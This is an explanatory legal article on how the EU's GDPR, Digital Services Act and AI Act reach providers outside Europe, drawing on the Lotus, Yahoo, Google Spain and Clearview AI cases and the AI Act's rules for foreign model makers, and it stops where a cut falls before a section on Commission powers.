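# How the EU enforces its digital laws against providers abroad, and where those laws conflict with foreign law

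## What are the EU's digital laws, and why does a provider's location matter?

The European Union (EU) regulates online services and artificial intelligence largely through three laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act. All three are EU regulations, so they apply directly in each of the 27 member states. They also cover companies with no office in the EU if those companies have certain kinds of connection with people there. This matters because many of the largest services Europeans use come from the United States and China.

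The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the oldest of the three, governs the processing of personal data, which covers almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person. A company must have a legal ground for the processing, tell people what it does with their data, and in many cases erase the data if they ask. Each member state has a data protection authority, a national regulator that investigates complaints and sets fines under Article 83 of the regulation. The authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters takes the lead, which is why the Irish authority handles so many American technology firms. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is half that for lesser breaches, such as poor record-keeping.

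The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers intermediaries, which are services that handle what other people put online, such as web hosts, social networks, marketplaces and search engines. It has applied in full since February 2024. Every member state must name a Digital Services Coordinator. *Digital Services Act Implementation in Selected EU Member States* (Law Library of Congress, 2025) describes these national regulators as responsible for the providers established on their own territory. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is the main supervisor of very large platforms and search engines, which it designates once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services have extra duties, such as assessing the risks they create for elections, public health and children. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a British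 law professor's running summary, the Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the list of designated services in August 2026, and nearly half of the listed companies are not American. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Regulators can add daily penalties for continued non-compliance, which Danish law, for example, caps at 5% of average *daily* turnover. For a company that takes in €36.5 billion a year, that cap would be €5 million a day.

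The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans a few uses of AI, such as systems that manipulate people in harmful ways. It requires chatbots to tell users that they are not human, and it places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, which are large models that can perform many different tasks. Under an amendment described in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, will apply from December 2027 and August 2028. The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and those inside very large platforms and search engines, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities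 supervise most other AI systems. The highest fine, for banned practices, is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Article 99). For makers of general-purpose models, the limit is €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher (Article 101).

### Making rules, judging cases, compelling obedience

A regulator still has to collect these large sums, and a company in California or Shenzhen may have no assets in Europe to seize. International lawyers divide a state's authority (its "jurisdiction") into three powers: making rules, judging cases under those rules in its courts, and compelling people to obey, for example by emptying a bank account or arresting a director. The third power, called enforcement jurisdiction, normally ends at the state's border.

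The vocabulary is a little treacherous here, because regulators use "enforcement" for nearly all of their work. When the Commission announced in August 2026 that it had started enforcing the AI Act, it meant that it could now investigate and fine. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists the powers: demanding documents, obtaining access to models, ordering corrections, imposing fines. Taking money from a company that refuses to pay is a further step, and it is the one most plainly tied to territory. (Lawyers disagree about whether sending a binding demand for documents to a company abroad already counts as compulsion.)

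The classic authority on how far a state's jurisdiction extends is a case about a shipping accident. Just before midnight on 2 August 1926, a French mail steamer, the *Lotus*, collided on the high seas with a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*. The collier broke in two, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked the officer of the watch, a French lieutenant named Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, and then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

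France argued that Turkey had to identify a rule of international law allowing it to try a foreigner for what he had done aboard a French ship. Turkey replied that it could try him unless a rule prohibited it. In 1927 the judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

The judges held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a treaty or custom allows it. But they found no such general ban on applying a state's laws, or the jurisdiction of its courts, to people and acts abroad. They wrote that international law leaves states "a wide measure of discretion" in doing so, limited only by specific prohibitions, and they found none that covered Demons. The collision had its effects on a Turkish ship, which they treated as equivalent to Turkish territory, and courts in many countries already regarded an offence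 as committed where its effects occurred.

The difference comes from where each power is used. Legislators who pass a law about foreign sailors are acting at home, and so are judges who try a sailor in their own courtroom. Foreign police officers who board a ship in Marseille without France's consent are acting on French soil, where policing is France's job. Turkey's penal code reflected this limit. Article 6, which France said the Turkish court had relied on, covered certain offences that foreigners committed abroad against Turkish subjects, provided that the offender "is arrested in Turkey". If the *Lotus* had turned round and sailed home, Turkey would have had the same law but could not have arrested the lieutenant in France without French consent.

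Hardly anyone disputes the judgment's rule against acting on another state's territory, but its broad permission for states to apply their laws to conduct abroad is less widely accepted. Later treaties on the law of the sea reversed the result for collisions, and many international lawyers now think that a state needs a real link with conduct abroad before it applies its law to it. Effects within the state's own territory are one such link. The EU relies on something similar, since its three laws concern services that people in the EU use or that affect them.

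### Yahoo and the Nazi auctions

A dispute over the American company Yahoo's website later tested all three powers. In 2000, users of the auction service on yahoo.com were offering Nazi memorabilia for sale. Displaying such objects is an offence under the French penal code. Yahoo's French subsidiary ran a separate site that followed French law, but people in France could still visit yahoo.com. Two French associations, the anti-racist league LICRA and the Jewish students' union UEJF, sued both companies in Paris. On 22 May 2000 the court ordered Yahoo to make the Nazi auctions inaccessible from France.

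Yahoo had two lines of defence. One was that the French court had no business hearing the case: the servers were in the United States, the service was meant for Americans, and the First Amendment, the US constitution's guarantee of free speech, would prevent any American court from carrying out the order. The County Court of Paris, in its *Interim Court Order* (2000) of 20 November, conceded part of this. Judging by its language, currency and delivery terms, the auction site was in general aimed at people in the United States. But the judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, thought that Nazi objects might interest buyers anywhere, and he noticed that Yahoo showed French-language advertising banners to visitors from France. It therefore knew that it was addressing French people. Difficulty in executing the decision in America, he added, was no reason for a French court to decline the case. That is the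 *Lotus* distinction in miniature: a court may judge even where it can't compel. (The banners did real work in this reasoning. EU law, too, mostly requires more than the bare accessibility of a site.)

Yahoo also argued that full compliance was technically impossible because it could not tell which users were in France. The court appointed three experts to examine this claim: Ben Laurie, François Wallon and Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols. They looked at IP addresses, the numbers that identify connected machines, which internet providers assign to their customers. The French association of internet providers told them that 20.57% of connections came through providers whose addresses did not show up as French. A survey found that 87% of people going online from home used one of the association's members. Multiplying the identifiable 79.43% by 87% gives an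 identifiable share of 69%, which the experts put at about 70%.

Most of the remainder came from international networks. AOL customers in France, for example, appeared to be in Virginia. Other users hid their address on purpose. Laurie and Wallon suggested asking visitors with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality, and estimated that the two methods together would filter out nearly 90%. Cerf was doubtful, pointing out that people can lie and that the site would have to ask users all over the world because of one French order. Gomez was largely unpersuaded, since Cerf had accepted the 70% figure at the hearing. The judge also noted that whoever sells an object learns the delivery address. He gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about €15,000) for every day of delay.

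France had made a rule, and a French court had judged a Californian company under it, but making Yahoo pay was a separate step. The associations could try to collect from Yahoo's assets in France, but they needed an American court to reach its assets in California, and they never went to one. Instead, on 21 December 2000, Yahoo asked a federal court in California to declare the French orders unenforceable in the United States. The court agreed in 2001, on First Amendment grounds.

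An appeal panel reversed that ruling in 2004. In *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme* (2006), eleven judges of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reheard the case and dismissed it by six votes to five. The six disagreed on why. Three thought that the Californian court had no power over two French associations that had merely sued in France. The other three thought that it did, but that the dispute was not yet ripe for decision. It was unclear whether Yahoo was still in breach. Early in 2001 it had banned most such items from its auctions, but copies of *Mein Kampf* and coins with swastikas remained on sale. Nobody had asked whether that was enough for the French court, which had already accepted compliance "in large measure" from the French subsidiary. It was also unclear whether obeying the orders would take anything away from American users. Judge William Fletcher wrote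 that if the orders had required that, it would have been "a different and much easier case".

The US Supreme Court declined to review the decision on 30 May 2006, according to *Yahoo Inc v UEJF and LICRA*, a summary by the United Nations crime office (UNODC). No appeal court ever ruled on whether the French orders could be enforced in America. The closest thing to an answer is a remark in a part of Fletcher's opinion that eight of the eleven judges joined. They thought enforcement of a penalty was extremely unlikely because American courts do not generally collect other countries' fines, not because of free speech. This was a prediction rather than a ruling, and American law on foreign orders has developed since.

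Yahoo removed most of the material within months of the French orders, but always maintained that it had done so for its own reasons. That claim weakened its case in the American court, because the judges took it as a sign that the orders had done the company little harm. The associations never asked for the daily penalty, but their lawyer told the American judges that they would keep the right to enforce the orders in France if Yahoo resumed its earlier practices. A company with a subsidiary in Paris has much more reason to take that seriously than a company with nothing in France.

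### Two words with several meanings

The Paris orders concerned users' access to a site. "Access" also very often means authorities' access to data, and a law can cover both. According to the Law Library of Congress, Belgium's law implementing the DSA requires providers to restrict access to content that the authorities consider illegal and to hand over information that helps an investigation. Similarly, very large platforms have to give researchers access to their data, and the Commission can obtain access to AI models to test them.

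"Blocking" is more confusing, because its meanings involve different people. Geo-blocking is when a provider refuses to serve visitors who appear to be in a certain place, either by choice or, like Yahoo, under an order. Network blocking is when an authority orders internet providers or other intermediaries to cut off access to a site, which doesn't require the site's provider to cooperate. The experts in Paris left measures by third parties out of their study because only the two Yahoo companies were before the court.

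A blocking statute (the term does not refer to blocking web traffic) is a law that forbids people to obey a foreign state's order or denies the order legal effect. Yahoo hoped a judge would do roughly the latter. The EU has had a blocking statute against certain American sanctions since 1996.

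## Is being visible from Europe enough for EU law to apply?

Visibility from Europe is usually not enough. The GDPR and the DSA both state that a website does not fall under their rules merely because people in Europe can open it. But a provider can come under either law without trying to attract Europeans. The GDPR applies if the provider monitors what they do, and the DSA can apply if enough of them use its service.

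To compare the tests, suppose that a small company with all its staff and servers in Ohio hosts an English-language forum about restoring old tractors. The forum has 2 million visitors a month, of whom 100,000 (5%) are in the EU. In its plain version, the forum is free, shows every visitor the same banner for an American parts dealer, and keeps only the data it needs to run accounts and block spam. In its commercial version, it also sells a premium membership priced in euros and carries behavioural advertising, which uses software to record what each visitor reads and pick advertisements to match.

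### An office in Europe

The most obvious way to come under the GDPR is to have an office in the EU. Article 3(1) covers any data processing that a company carries out "in the context of" the work of an EU establishment, even if the processing itself happens elsewhere. An establishment is a stable presence through which a company really operates, such as a branch or subsidiary. The phrase "in the context of" is broad, and the leading case on it is *Google Spain* (2014).

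Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, objected that a Google search for his name brought up two newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction of his property to recover debts. Google's American parent company ran the search engine. Its Spanish subsidiary sold advertising space and, Google argued, had no part in the searches. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, thought that this did not matter. The advertising made the search engine profitable, so the judges treated the two activities as inextricably linked and applied EU data protection law to the search results. (They were interpreting a directive from 1995, but the GDPR kept the relevant words.)

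The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR (Article 3)* (2019) is the fullest guide to Article 3. In it, the EU's national data protection authorities jointly explain how they read the article. They think a single employee or agent in the EU can sometimes count as an establishment. One of their examples is an online shop that processes all its data in China but has an office in Berlin to run its European marketing. Even if the Berlin staff never touch customer data, the GDPR covers the shop's processing for its EU sales, because the marketing helps make those sales profitable.

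An employee in the EU does not bring a company's data processing under the GDPR if the employee's work is unrelated to that processing. The Court of Justice held in 2016, in a case involving Amazon, that a company does not have an establishment in a country merely because people there can open its website.

The Ohio company has no establishment in the EU in either version of the example. But if it hired someone in Dublin to sell advertising space to European parts dealers, its position would start to resemble Google's in Spain.

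An establishment in the EU also benefits the company, which can then usually deal mainly with its lead authority. The European Data Protection Board points out that a company without an EU establishment can't use this arrangement, so it may have to deal with the authorities of several countries separately.

### Signs that a provider wants European customers

Article 3(2) applies the GDPR to companies with no establishment in the EU when they process data about people who are in the EU and the processing relates to offering those people goods or services or to monitoring their behaviour there. The people can be of any nationality, as long as they are in the EU. The GDPR therefore does not cover a bank in Taiwan merely because some of its local customers are German citizens. It does cover an American city-guide app that serves tourists while they walk around Paris and Rome, even if the tourists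 are American.

A service doesn't have to cost anything, so a free forum can count. But the company must have some intention to serve people in the EU. According to recital 23, the test is whether it is "apparent" that the company "envisages" offering services to people in at least one member state. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. They create no duties themselves, but judges use them to interpret the articles.) The mere accessibility of a website is not enough to show this, and neither are contact details, such as an email address, or the use of a language that is common in the company's own country. Using a European language or currency, with the option of ordering in that language, may be enough, and so may mentioning customers in the EU.

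Much of this comes from *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof*, a 2010 judgment in which the Court of Justice decided two consumer contract disputes together. Pammer, an Austrian, had booked a voyage on a freighter that a German agency advertised online. He wanted his money back because he thought the ship did not match its description. Heller, a German, had found an Austrian hotel on the internet, was unhappy with it, and left without paying. EU law lets consumers litigate at home if the trader "directs" its activities to their country, so the Court had to decide when a website does that. It held that the trader must have shown an intention to do business with consumers there.

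The Board uses the judgment as a guide to the GDPR, and its list of possible signs is worth knowing because similar ones recur in the DSA:

- naming the EU or a member state in connection with the product
- paying a search engine to bring in consumers from the EU, or advertising to them
- the international nature of the business itself, as with some tourism
- giving a special address or phone number for customers in an EU country
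- using a web address that ends in ".de" or ".eu", for example, when the company is based elsewhere
- giving travel directions from EU countries
- quoting satisfied customers from various EU countries
- using a language or currency other than the usual one in the company's own country
- delivering to the EU

Several of these prove little on their own, and the Board wants regulators to consider them together. It gives a Turkish website that sells printed photo albums as a clear case where the GDPR applies. The site is in English, French, Dutch and German, takes euros, and delivers only to France, Germany and the Benelux countries. (That makes five EU countries, although the Board counts six.)

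In a harder example, a Swiss university opens a master's degree to anyone with good German and English, does not specifically advertise it in EU universities, and takes payment only in Swiss francs. The Board thinks the GDPR does not cover applications for the degree, and it does not consider how many come from Germany. The university also advertises summer courses at German and Austrian universities, and the GDPR does cover applications for those. The test applies to each processing activity separately, so the GDPR can cover only part of a company's business.

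The plain tractor forum should count as a purely American service. Many Irish and Maltese people speak English, but so do the forum's American users, so the language doesn't show whom the company intends to serve. The argument is weaker if the company knows it has many European visitors. The Board excludes services that reach people in the EU "inadvertently or incidentally", and 100,000 European visitors in the owner's statistics every month are hardly inadvertent. They may still be incidental, since the forum does nothing differently because of them, and recital 23 concerns what a company envisages offering rather than whom it notices. Similarly, the Paris judge in the Yahoo case relied on the French-language banners as well as the site's accessibility.

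Euro prices change the answer because, together with a working order form, they are good evidence that the company wants customers in the eurozone. Customers in Ohio don't need them. The GDPR would then cover how the company handles the data of people in the EU to whom it offers the membership, but not the data of the other 1.9 million visitors.

### When Europeans simply turn up

The DSA has its own test. Under Article 2, it applies to intermediary services offered to people or businesses in the EU, wherever the provider is established. Article 3 defines offering a service as *enabling* people in a member state to use it, provided that the provider has a "substantial connection" to the EU. An establishment in the EU creates such a connection. Without one, the connection depends on facts such as whether the provider targets one or more member states, or has a significant number of users there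 relative to the population.

Recital 8 lists familiar signs of targeting, namely language, currency, the possibility of ordering, and a local web address. It adds some that suit large online services, such as offering an app in a country's app store, advertising locally, and providing customer service in the local language. The recital does not repeat the GDPR's exception for the language of the company's own country. This probably makes little difference in practice, because the recital also refers to the consumer rule behind *Pammer*, under which a language counts only if it is foreign to the trader.

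The test based on the number of users does not depend on the provider's intention. Because the DSA joins the two tests with "or", a regulator who can show a significant number of users does not also have to show targeting. As worded, the DSA can therefore apply to a site that never sought European users.

A free Brazilian video-sharing site might be in Portuguese, with no advertising in Europe and no European currency. If it became popular in Portugal, which has fewer than 11 million people, it could easily have 500,000 users there, nearly 5% of the population. The site's language would not be evidence of targeting, because Portuguese is the language of Brazil, but it would be hard to call the audience insignificant.

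Having many users in a country is different from merely being accessible there, and recital 8 rules out only "mere technical accessibility". Most of the sites that people in Portugal can open have almost no visitors there. The owner of an open website does not choose how many foreigners visit it, but there is still a reason to count users in a law about online content. If a large part of a country's population uses a service, illegal material on it can do a lot of harm there, whatever the owner intended.

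The DSA gives no figure for "significant". The figure can't be the threshold for very large platforms, because the DSA also applies to services far below that. The tractor forum's 100,000 visitors are about one in 4,500 of the EU's 450 million people, which is surely too few. But visitors can also be counted in a single member state. If they were spread evenly, about 1,200 would be in Ireland and fewer than 130 in Malta. An English-language site would probably have more than its share in both. Even if 20,000 were in Ireland, they would be less than 0.4% of the population. It would be surprising if a regulator thought that enough, though nothing in the DSA rules it out.

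So the plain forum is very likely outside the DSA. The commercial version is probably inside because of its euro prices. The behavioural advertising adds little to this test, since software that matches advertisements to reading habits need not pay any attention to countries. Advertisements aimed at people in Germany would be different. (The AI Act works differently again, and can apply because of where people use a system's output.)

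### Monitoring people's behaviour

Behavioural advertising matters most under the monitoring part of Article 3(2) of the GDPR. This part applies if a company's processing relates to monitoring what people do while they are in the EU, even if the company doesn't want any of them as customers. Under recital 24, the test is whether someone tracks people on the internet, including the "potential subsequent use" of techniques for profiling them. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their interests or movements.

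Privacy World's legal blog post *Article 3(2) of the GDPR and the second criterion* notes that the final version of the Board's guidelines includes behavioural advertising among its examples of monitoring. The commercial forum would therefore come under the GDPR even if it charged only in dollars. There is a good argument that the plain forum is not monitoring its users, because the Board takes the word "monitoring" to imply that a company has a specific purpose for collecting and reusing data about behaviour, and keeping out spam is not that sort of purpose.

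The most detailed argument about what monitoring means has taken place in Britain, which kept the GDPR's rules in its own law, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. It concerns Clearview AI, an American company whose software copies photographs of faces from public websites, along with details such as the page's address and any accompanying text. An algorithm turns each face into a list of numbers, called a vector, and stores similar faces near each other. A client who uploads a photograph of an unknown person receives up to 120 matching pictures, with links to their sources. In October 2022 the database held over 20 billion images and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day.

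In May 2022 the British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, fined Clearview £7,552,800 and served an enforcement notice on it. (Several EU authorities have also fined it.) Clearview had no office, servers or current clients in Britain. Its clients were police forces, security agencies and their contractors in countries including the United States, Brazil, Mexico and Panama. The company argued that the regulator had no power over it.

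Clearview won at first, in the First-tier Tribunal's *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023). The GDPR does not define behaviour, so the panel began by asking what it is. It decided that a description of behaviour will contain a verb. Height and hair colour are not behaviour, but where people are, what they are holding and whom they associate with can be. The panel found that Clearview's clients monitored behaviour when they used search results to work out such things, and that a single search could be enough.

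The panel did not think that Clearview itself monitored anyone. Sorting faces by their vectors was "an automated, mathematical exercise" that made no use of behaviour. But Clearview's clients could not have done their monitoring without the database, so the company's processing was "related to" that monitoring, and Article 3(2) was satisfied. Clearview still won, because under Article 2(2)(a) the GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law. The panel held that the work of foreign governments falls outside that scope, because one state should not try to control another, and it treated Clearview's processing as part of that work.

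The regulator appealed, and the Upper Tribunal reversed the result on 6 October 2025 in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated*. The three judges read Article 2(2)(a) as a provision about how powers are divided between the EU and its member states, not about foreign governments. Both sides agreed that British regulators could not regulate a foreign state's own processing. But Clearview is a private company, and the judges saw no reason to extend its clients' protection to it.

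They also went further than the earlier panel on monitoring. Anya Proops, Clearview's barrister, argued that monitoring requires someone to do something with the data, such as analysing it or looking through it. Clearview's staff could not see the pictures, and the system sorted them by face, not by behaviour. Jamie Susskind, for the regulator, replied that a hotel that leaves a security camera running in its lobby is monitoring the people who pass through, even if nobody ever watches the recording.

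The judges agreed with him because someone had gathered the material so that it would be available if needed. A person who wants to keep track of people's behaviour will sort the material by name or face. The evidence included what Clearview had collected about one man. It had police mugshots and pictures showing him repeatedly with the same child, performing music, smoking, holding a large quantity of dollar bills, and with a handgun tucked into his belt or pocket. All of this was in the database and searchable before any client had asked about the man.

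Proops also argued that even if the clients were monitoring people, the law should apply to them and not to a supplier that can't know what they do with its results. She urged the judges to read the law as narrowly as possible because it applies in other countries, but conceded that on an ordinary reading Clearview would be in "grave difficulty". The judges saw no need for a specially narrow reading of a provision that expressly applies abroad. They also pointed to Clearview's marketing, which presented the service as a way to learn about people as well as to identify them. They held that Clearview monitors behaviour itself and, in the alternative, that its processing is related to its clients' monitoring.

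The evidence about people *in Britain* was thinner. The First-tier Tribunal thought it "inevitable" that so large a database included some of them. It was less sure that they would appear in the results of, say, a Brazilian police search, but concluded that clients had more likely than not monitored the behaviour of some people in Britain. It inferred this without evidence that a foreign client had found any particular person there. Proops argued that it was disproportionate to apply the whole regulation because of such a small connection. The Upper Tribunal judges answered that the territorial test has no minimum. Proportionality matters later, when a regulator decides whether to impose a penalty and how large to make it.

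The service also had a more direct connection with Britain, because British clients had tried it between June 2019 and March 2020 and made 721 searches. But the regulator had not pursued this point before the First-tier Tribunal, so the Upper Tribunal rejected the ground of appeal based on it. The regulator's other three grounds succeeded, according to its own account, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (ICO, 2025).

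The hotel camera example shows that monitoring doesn't require anyone to watch, but it is only partly persuasive. A camera creates a record of behaviour, whereas Clearview copies pictures that others have already published, as an image search engine does. The Upper Tribunal considered Clearview different because it files the pictures by person and does so with a view to later profiling. The judges accepted that merely gathering such data would probably not count as monitoring.

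Much therefore depends on why a company keeps the data. Even the plain tractor forum stores each member's posts, sorted by member, and the First-tier Tribunal counted what people write as behaviour. The forum presumably isn't covered because it keeps the posts so that others can read about tractors. If the company started selling searches of members' posts to employers, its position would be much more like Clearview's.

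Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal of England and Wales scheduled a hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes three questions: whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its processing relates to its clients' monitoring, and whether work for foreign states takes that processing outside the law. This account relies on the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator in the case. According to the charity, Clearview must lose if the judges answer yes to the first question, because the company claims no immunity for its own activities. The role of foreign police becomes decisive only if the clients alone do the monitoring.

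Clearview AI says that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). No judgment appears to have come out by early December 2026. The appeal concerns the EU's GDPR as well as the British version, because some of the processing took place while the EU regulation still applied in Britain (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope of GDPR*). The ruling will therefore matter outside Britain too. It won't bind courts in the EU, but they will have to interpret the same words.

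### Where accessibility is enough

Accessibility can be enough in one part of EU law, the rules on which court may hear a claim for damages. Someone who suffers a wrong can generally sue in the member state where the damage occurs, and the Court of Justice has interpreted this rule broadly for copyright on the internet.

In *Pinckney* (2013), an Austrian company had pressed a Toulouse musician's songs on CDs without his permission, and British companies were selling them online. He sued the Austrian company in France. The Court of Justice held that a French court could hear the case if French law protected his rights and people in its area could buy the CDs from a website accessible there. The website did not have to be directed at France. *Hejduk* (2015) was a clearer case because nobody was selling anything. An Austrian photographer sued a German company in Vienna for putting her pictures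 of buildings on its website. The company objected that its site was aimed at Germany, but the Court held that this was irrelevant because people in Austria could open the site.

Accessibility is enough for a court but too little for a regulator for three reasons. First, a court that accepts a case has not yet decided whether the defendant did anything wrong, or even which country's law applies. Second, the Court of Justice limited the damages each court could award, so the French court could compensate only for harm in France and the Austrian court only for harm in Austria. By contrast, once the GDPR applies to some processing, the company must meet all the regulation's duties for that processing. Third, both defendants were already in the EU, so the only question was *which* member state's courts would hear the claim.

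For that last reason, the two judgments do not directly help anyone sue a company in Ohio. The EU rule on damages claims covers defendants in the member states and mostly leaves other defendants to each country's own law. Some of these laws are broad, such as Article 14 of the French Civil Code, which allows French citizens to sue foreigners in France with hardly any other connection to the country. A French photographer whose pictures appeared on the plain tractor forum could probably sue its owner in Paris, even though neither the GDPR nor the DSA would apply to the site.

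## How do EU rules reach AI models and services made abroad?

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers companies outside the EU when the output of their AI systems "is used in the Union", even if they sell nothing to Europeans.

The act calls the trained program itself a model, and a working product that contains a model, such as a chatbot, a system. A provider develops a system or model and offers it under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

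### Sending a product to Europe, or only its results

The first rule comes from EU product law, under which a Korean kettle sold in a Lyon shop has to meet European safety standards. Few people would describe this as Europe governing Korea. Suppose a company in Seoul trains a language model on its own servers and sells access over the internet to software developers in Lyon. Even with no staff in Europe, it has placed the model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time. Recital 97 in AGORA's archive copy of *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) mentions downloads and remote access as ways of doing this.

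The case for applying EU rules is weaker when Europeans just happen to find a product online. A 2019 EU regulation on product checks, which also governs AI systems, treats an online offer as an offer on the EU market if the seller targets customers there. Signs of targeting, such as euro prices and local advertising, therefore matter here too.

The second rule, which is more unusual, applies the act to firms abroad when the output of their AI systems is used in the EU. For example, a Dutch supermarket chain might receive 4,000 applications for warehouse jobs and pay a firm in Bangalore to narrow them down. The firm ranks the applicants with software that it wrote itself and has never sold, then sends back 200 names with scores. The chain interviews the best 50. The software never leaves India and nobody in the Netherlands operates it, but the act covers the firm because the chain uses the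 scores in the Netherlands.

The legislators anticipated almost exactly this arrangement. *Recital 22*, in the European Commission's online edition of the act, describes a company in the EU that contracts work out to a foreign operator of a high-risk AI system. The act lists software that sorts job applications as high-risk. Without the second rule, the chain could avoid the act by sending its applicants' data abroad and receiving only the scores.

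The firm is clearly a deployer, because it uses the software in its work. It is less clear whether the firm is also a provider, which matters because most of the heavier duties for high-risk systems, such as testing and documentation, fall on providers. The act defines a provider as someone who places a system on the market or puts it into service, and both phrases refer to the EU. Read strictly, this means a firm that keeps its software in India is not a provider. A court would probably avoid that reading, because the second rule expressly mentions providers, and the strict reading would leave it hardly any foreign providers that the first rule didn't already cover.

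Article 2 and its explanation in recital 22 also differ on intent. The article applies if the output *is used* in the EU, whereas the recital refers to output that is *intended* to be used there. If the Bangalore firm ranked applicants for a Canadian client, and the client passed the scores to its branch in Lyon without telling the firm, the firm would be covered under the article's wording but not under the recital's.

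Intention ought to matter, because the literal reading goes very far. If the tractor forum in Ohio added a chatbot for repair questions, a member in Cork who followed its advice would be using its output in the EU. The bare accessibility of the site would then be nearly enough for the AI Act to apply, which is the result that the GDPR and the DSA both avoid. (The consequences would be mild in this case. The forum would mainly have to tell people that they were talking to a machine.)

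A provider can't necessarily avoid EU rules by forbidding European use in its terms. The guidelines on high-risk systems discuss the limits of relying only on such terms, according to a briefing by the London law firm Slaughter and May (2026).

The AI Act deals with foreign governments more explicitly than the GDPR, which does not address them, an omission that caused much argument in the Clearview case. The act does not apply to foreign public authorities that use AI under agreements on police or judicial cooperation with the EU or its members, if they protect people's rights adequately. It also exempts systems whose output is used in the EU only for military, defence or national security purposes.

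### What foreign model makers have to do

The rule about output covers only AI systems. The maker of a general-purpose model comes under the act by placing the model on the EU market. Article 53 then requires it to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the material it used for training.

Providers of the most powerful models have extra duties because of what the act calls systemic risk. The act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. According to a Commission statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the risks include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and "cyber offense".

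Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the EU market. The representative must check that the provider has written the documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, and give the AI Office whatever the office needs to judge compliance. The office can contact the representative as well as, or instead of, the provider.

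If the Korean company appointed a law firm in Dublin, the AI Office would have someone in Europe to answer its letters, but it might not be able to make the firm pay a fine. Article 101, on fines for these models, refers to providers and does not mention representatives.

If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and immediately tell the AI Office why. This alerts the AI Office to a possible breach, but it also removes the office's local contact when that contact would be most useful.

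The AI Act does not require providers of open models to appoint a representative in the EU. To qualify, a provider must let people use, change and share the model freely, and publish its weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information about its use. Such providers are also exempt from the documentation duties, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. A small open model from a Chinese developer can therefore circulate in Europe without a representative there. These exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk, so a very large model needs a representative however open it is. Data protection law applies separately, as the authorities' orders against the Chinese company DeepSeek show.

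### Copyright and training abroad

EU copyright law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. Article 4(3) of a 2019 directive provides for this reservation, usually called an opt-out. The copyright policy that the AI Act requires must include a way to find and respect opt-outs.

Recital 106 of the act extends this duty to every provider with a model on the EU market, "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the training takes place. Suppose a newspaper in Hamburg puts a machine-readable opt-out on its website, and a Californian company copies its articles to servers in Virginia and trains a model on them there. According to the recital, the company must respect the opt-out if it wants to sell the model in Europe.

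Lawyers object that copyright is territorial. German law gives the newspaper rights over copying in Germany, and American law decides whether the copying in Virginia was lawful. If the Virginia copying was lawful, the newspaper has no claim in either country. Article 53 supports this objection because it requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law. A company could say that its policy is to obey that law wherever it applies, and that it doesn't apply in Virginia.

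The reply is that the AI Act sets a condition for selling a product in Europe and does not make the copying itself illegal, much as a rule about toys can require a foreign factory to leave out certain paints. The Wolters Kluwer legal blog post *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* quotes the recital's reason for the rule, which is to keep a "level playing field" among model makers. Otherwise a company that trained its model in a country with looser rules would have an advantage over one that trained in Paris. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes the same aim as preventing regulatory arbitrage, meaning choosing a country for its weak rules.

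This is a good answer to the objection that the EU lacks the power to make such a rule. Legislators who set conditions for their own market are acting within their own territory, as the *Lotus* judges would have recognised. It answers the objection about wording less fully, because a recital cannot create a duty that the article leaves out. Supporters of the rule can reply that Article 53 itself mentions opt-outs, and that a duty to respect them would achieve little if companies could escape it by renting servers outside the EU.

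Even if the recital prevails, the Hamburg newspaper would still need its own copyright claim to get damages. Under *Recital 108*, the AI Office checks whether a provider has a copyright policy and has published its summary, without examining individual works. The Commission could fine the Californian company for having no proper policy, but the fine would go to the EU.

### What the Commission can demand

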